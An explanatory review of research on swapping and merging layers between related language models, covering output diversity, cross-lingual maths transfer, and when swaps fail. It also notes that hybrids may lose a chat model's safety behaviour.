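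A shared origin also helps. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) scored how similar the activations of pretrained models were to those of their instruction-tuned versions, with 1 as the maximum. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. Most layers would therefore receive nearly the same kind of input in either version.

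In the two-weight example, replacing one weight with one from an unrelated solution ruined the network. Swapping does much less damage when the models are related. If a model starts at (1, 1) and further training moves it to (1.1, 1.1), the product rises from 1 to 1.21. Either hybrid, (1, 1.1) or (1.1, 1), has a product of 1.1, about halfway between the products of the two models.

Zhao and colleagues also exchanged blocks of layers between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. In one test with the 13-billion-weight model, the hybrids worked about as well as the originals. Replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Zhao and colleagues take this as a hint that new knowledge is stored in the middle layers, but the differences are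 too small to show that. The study deliberately left out models with preference training.

Choosing each layer of a 32-layer network from one of two models gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. Researchers keep the number manageable by swapping blocks of consecutive layers.

### One split, tested at every depth

The simplest hybrid has a single split. In *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka took layers 1 to i from a chat version and all higher layers from its pretrained model. The averaging ratio of layer l is therefore

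- 1, if l ≤ i
- 0, if l > i

The hybrids of chat and pretrained models were meant to recover some of the variety that chat models lose, without further training. Trying every possible split gave 31 hybrids for LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and 27 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28. Each hybrid took its token embeddings from the chat version and the weights that produce the final token probabilities from the pretrained model.

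Each model wrote ten answers to each of 500 inputs in four tasks: translating Japanese into English, summarising articles, writing stories and continuing dialogues. Sumita and colleagues then measured how much the ten answers to the same input differed. Lexical diversity concerns wording:

D_lex = 1 − average BLEU of each answer against the other nine

Semantic diversity concerns meaning. A separate model turns each answer y into a list of numbers e(y) that represents its content, and the measure averages the distance over all 45 pairs of answers:

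D_sem = average of 1 − cos(e(y), e(y′))

"The film was dull" and "I found the movie boring" differ a lot on the first measure and little on the second.

They measured quality only for translation and summarisation, using automatic scores (COMET and BERTScore) that compare an answer with a reference text. Stories and dialogues have too many good answers for a single reference to be a fair standard.

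Sumita and colleagues compared the hybrids with temperature sampling, the usual way to get more varied answers. A higher temperature flattens the next-token probabilities, so the model picks unlikely words more often. The researchers ran both original models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 2 and all the hybrids at a temperature of 1.

To compare whole trade-off curves, they used the hypervolume, which is the area between a method's best points and a fixed reference point. The reference point combined the lower diversity and the lower quality of the two original models at temperature 1. For example, suppose the reference point has diversity 0.2 and quality 0.7, and a method reaches (0.5, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.9). The rectangles from the reference point to these two points have areas of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. They overlap by 0.01, so the hypervolume is 0.04. The table gives hypervolumes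 multiplied by 1,000.

| Diversity measure | Model and task | Hybrids | Pretrained model, all temperatures | Chat version, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | LLaMA 2, translation | 43.80 | 11.89 | 15.98 |
| Lexical | LLaMA 2, summaries | 25.99 | 2.16 | 9.64 |
| Lexical | Qwen 2.5, translation | 5.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lexical | Qwen 2.5, summaries | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic | LLaMA 2, translation | 17.61 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
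| Semantic | LLaMA 2, summaries | 10.34 | 2.83 | 3.34 |
| Semantic | Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.53 | 11.99 | 0.00 |
| Semantic | Qwen 2.5, summaries | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

With LLaMA 2, the hybrids achieve a larger area than a user could get by choosing between the two original models at any of the tested temperatures. That user's area is at most the sum of the last two columns. For translation, this sum is 27.87 on lexical diversity, compared with 43.80 for the hybrids, and 14.83 on semantic diversity, compared with 17.61.

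The Qwen results are weaker. The zeros mean that no tested temperature beat the reference point on both measures, so the hybrids won on lexical diversity with only small areas. On semantic diversity, the hybrids had no significant advantage over the pretrained Qwen model with its temperature varied.

As the chat version supplied more layers, semantic diversity generally fell from the pretrained model's level towards the chat version's. Lexical diversity was less predictable. In many tasks, some hybrids used more varied wording than either original model. The number that did so in these tasks ranged from 2 of the 31 hybrids for LLaMA 2 dialogues to 25 of the 31 for LLaMA 2 stories.

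A mismatch where the two models meet might make the wording more random, much as a higher temperature does, but randomness alone would not explain how well the hybrids balance variety and quality. In translation and summarisation, at least 30 of the 31 LLaMA 2 hybrids had a combination of wording variety and quality that no tested temperature matched on both measures.

The results support layer swapping over temperature sampling, but the study did not compare the hybrids with a uniform average of every layer of the same two models.

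### Reversing the order

Sumita and colleagues expected wording to depend more on the lower layers and meaning more on the upper ones. To test this, they built a second set of hybrids with lower layers from the pretrained model and upper layers from the chat version.

At the same split, the original order gave significantly more varied wording than the reversed order in 27 to 30 of the 31 LLaMA 2 comparisons, depending on the task. In Qwen, it did so in 22 to 26 of 27 comparisons for three tasks but in only 9 of 27 for translation. The reversed hybrids almost never had more semantic diversity than the pretrained model.

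Comparing the two orders at the same split also changes the number of chat layers. In LLaMA 2, the original order uses 8 chat layers at i = 8 and the reversed order uses 24. At i = 24, these numbers are swapped. The original order won at nearly every split, so the number of chat layers can't fully explain the difference, and order must matter too.

This fits the expectation that depth matters, but it doesn't show that lower layers control wording. If lower layers alone controlled it, a hybrid with the chat version's lower layers should be about as varied in wording as the chat version, but it was more varied than both originals. Swapping a fixed number of layers at different depths would be a cleaner test, as Sumita and colleagues suggest.

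### Gaps in the evidence on quality and safety

These tests prompted every model in plain text, without a chat template (the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends). Plain text suits a pretrained model, which has learned to continue documents, but puts a chat model at a disadvantage.

This probably explains why the Qwen chat version scored below its pretrained model in both translation and summarisation. Every Qwen hybrid scored above the chat version. If the unfamiliar format caused the chat version's low score, the hybrids may only have been better at handling plain text, rather than recovering skills lost to an alignment tax. In LLaMA 2, quality generally rose as the chat version supplied more layers, so there was no comparable loss to recover.

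Sumita and colleagues did not measure safety either. They warn that the hybrids may lose some of the chat version's safe behaviour, because the upper layers of each hybrid come from the pretrained model. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants more varied answers from a public chatbot, and filling it would require testing refusals at every split.

### Restoring the first and last layers

Mathematics training data is plentiful in English but scarce in many other languages. To get around this, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained one on English maths problems and the other on general, non-mathematical instructions in the target language.

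They first looked for parts of the maths model's update that they could discard. Choosing individual rows of weights by the size of their change did not help much, because the model needed 70–80% of its weights updated to keep its gains. Choosing by depth worked better, and the model kept its improvement in mathematics when they reset the first five and last two layers to their pretrained values.

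Those seven positions were then free for layers from the language model. The method goes through the weights and fills each position as follows:

1. Take the lowest and highest layers from the language model.
2. Take the middle layers from the maths model.
3. In a transition zone of up to two layers at each boundary, average the matching layers of both models.
4. Average the weights outside the layers, such as the token embeddings.

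Taking the bottom three to five layers and up to two of the top layers from the language model gave broadly similar results, although weaker languages such as Telugu tended to benefit from taking more.

The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into several languages. Bandarkar and colleagues trained three versions of each specialist, so each figure in the two merging columns is a mean over nine pairs. The weight-averaging results use the best of several settings, while the layer-swapping results use one default setting.

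| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | Maths model | Averaging | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Layer swapping scored higher than the original Llama model in all four languages. It clearly beat both specialists in Swahili and Telugu, where Llama was weakest. In Bengali and Japanese, the maths model did better by itself. In Japanese, it scored 42.7, compared with 40.1 for the best swapping configuration.

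Training one model on the Swahili and maths data together gave 32.1, almost the same as swapping. The main advantage of swapping is that it can combine existing models without another training run. However, swapping slightly lowered the English average, from 66.2 for the maths model to 64.7 for the Swahili hybrids.

The transition layers were meant to prevent a sudden change from one model's layers to the other's, but the researchers found no statistically significant benefit from them. They suggest that the specialists, trained on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each, had not trained long enough to diverge, and they expect averaged layers to become necessary after longer training.

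A later experiment casts doubt on that prediction. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah trained each specialist on about 10 billion tokens and swapped a block of layers with no transition zone. The swap still improved accuracy. They did not test whether averaged layers would have improved it further.

### Resetting layers or freezing them

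If a layer's update is unnecessary, freezing the layer during training might seem simpler than resetting it afterward. Bandarkar and Peng (2025) compared the two methods on four chat models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*. They trained the models on English mathematics and averaged the models' scores on English problems.

| Layers without a maths update | Frozen during training | Reset after training |
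|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| First 6 and last 2 | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| First 8 and last 4 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| All except the first 8 and last 4 | 78.2% | 78.9% |

The models scored 78.4% before this training, which added only 1.7 points. Resetting the first six and last two layers kept nearly all of that gain, while resetting the middle layers lost most of it. This repeats the earlier finding on more models, though the small gain makes the differences hard to judge.

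Resetting layers after training did as well as freezing them, or slightly better. Bandarkar and Peng conclude that training every layer leads to better updates in the layers worth keeping, even if the others are later reset. If this also holds for preference training, restoring layers afterwards could work better than freezing them from the start. Tests that freeze the lower layers to see whether their changes were needed would also be harder to interpret, because freezing those layers can change what the rest of the network learns.

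The experiments on mathematics and language used only supervised fine-tuning. The chat models in the later study had already been through their developers' usual training, but Bandarkar and Peng did not undo any of it. These experiments show that some updates from training on mathematics are expendable, but the updates from preference training may be distributed differently across the layers.

### Why the studies keep different layers

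Sumita and colleagues kept the chat version's lower layers because they wanted varied answers and expected the pretrained model's upper layers to supply variety in meaning. Bandarkar and colleagues instead returned the lowest layers to their pretrained weights. They wanted to keep a newly learned skill, and they found that the layers at both ends contributed little to it.

Methods for reducing the alignment tax have a third aim, which is to recover old skills while keeping the behaviour that preference training produced. They usually move the lower layers furthest back toward their pretrained values, as LiNeS does. Among hybrids with a single split, the closest match is the reversed order, with pretrained layers at the bottom and chat layers at the top.

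Sumita and colleagues reported only the diversity of the reversed hybrids, not the quality of their translations and summaries. Scoring them would be an easy first check on whether completely swapping the lower layers preserves skill. A full test would also need reward scores, chat templates and a starting model from just before preference training.

One could also test restoring the bottom and top layers while keeping the middle layers from the aligned model. This would suit a model whose preference signals lie mainly in the middle layers, as Chaudhury's patching results suggest. It would fail in a model like the one Zhu and colleagues trained, where the whole effect of DPO came from the bottom layer.

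### When swaps fail

Misplacing the boundary between the two models' layers by just two layers can change the merged model's behaviour. Lasbordes and colleagues wanted models that reason in the user's own language, which usually lowers accuracy compared with reasoning in English. They made specialist models from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and copied layers 13–22 (counting from 0) from the English specialist into the others.

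The French model's average accuracy on five tests rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, close to the 75.0% of a model that received French questions but reasoned in English. The French model kept reasoning in French as long as the borrowed block ended by layer 22, but no longer did so reliably when the block extended further.

In the Chinese model, the same block made about 60% of the reasoning texts switch to English partway through. Ending the block at layer 20 stopped the switching, but accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. The best boundary therefore depends on the specialist, even when the design and the original pretrained model are the same.

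The source of the layers also mattered. The French model scored 72.3% with the Chinese specialist's middle layers and 72.1% with the German specialist's, no better than on its own. The gain came from something the English layers did better rather than from mixing two models.

Tests that swap layers within a single network show that some models tolerate swapping much better than others. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) either overwrote one layer's weights with another's (replacement) or swapped the positions of two layers (interchange), then measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are unchanged.

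In Llama-3.1-8B, replacement between neighbouring layers gave a divergence below 0.05 for 27 of 31 pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the lowest divergence among 102 nearby pairs was 0.171. Interchange gave lower divergences, with 18 of the same Qwen pairs below 0.10. In the older GPT-2-Medium, all neighbouring pairs were below 0.10 except the first two layers, where the divergence was 2.60.

Replacement also became more disruptive relative to interchange during training. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gap between the divergences from replacement and interchange rose from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end. One plausible reason is that each layer becomes specialised for its own place in the network.

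These tests are harsher than swapping layers between a model and its descendant, because they move a layer to the wrong depth. Bandarkar and colleagues kept each restored layer at the depth where it had been trained, which may be why they could safely restore the first five layers even though GPT-2-Medium's first layer was so hard to replace.

Garcia's results on averaging show the same contrast. Merging layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium by averaging their weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 677%, while deleting layer 5 raised it by only 5.1%. The two layers apparently do similar work with very different weights, so a layer with their averaged weights can't do the work of either. Averaging the same layer of a starting model and its aligned version is much less likely to cause this problem.

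Garcia recommends measuring both kinds of divergence on the actual model before removing or merging layers. Removing three layers from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 10.2% when Garcia chose the layers by interchange scores, but by 48.1% when Garcia chose them by replacement scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were almost equal, at 40.3% and 39.1%.

A similar check for a hybrid of two models would compare the hybrid's next-token probabilities with those of both originals at every possible split. This needs only unlabelled prompts and would reveal a badly broken hybrid, but it could miss a rare but important change, such as a failure to refuse dangerous requests.

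### Models that have drifted too far apart

The more two models have changed since their common origin, the less likely it is that their weights can be combined. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between two model families in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*. They tested methods that add or mix updates rather than swap layers, but the same drift could also give a swapped layer unfamiliar input.

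In the harder case, they tried to restore general science skill to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had trained on a large amount of extra mathematics. It averaged 12.3 on science in nine languages, against 25.5 for the general chat model. Three standard merging methods preserved its mathematical skill but raised its science score only to 13.0–13.4.

The same methods worked well on three LLaMA 2 specialists with lighter fine-tuning, one of which had been trained with DPO. The best specialist averaged 38.4 on mathematics, science and code, and the merged models reached 41.0–41.6. Typical differences in activations were about ten times smaller than between the Qwen models. Jin and colleagues think these smaller differences explain the better result, though they note that the two Qwen models also had mismatched configurations.

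Preference training is usually closer to the lighter case, which is encouraging for both averaging and swapping. A hybrid of a pretrained model and a heavily trained chat version may be riskier because more training separates the two.

Whole layers may also be the wrong unit to transfer. Jin and colleagues looked for the parts of each layer whose activations differed most between two models on a particular skill. These parts were spread over all the layers but made up only 4.73% of the weights. Transferring only them raised the science score to 16.0, better than the standard methods but still far below 25.5.

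*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* selects which model to take weights from separately for the attention step and the feed-forward network within each layer. If preference training damages a skill through small changes in every layer, removing all the damage by swapping whole layers would also remove all of the preference training.
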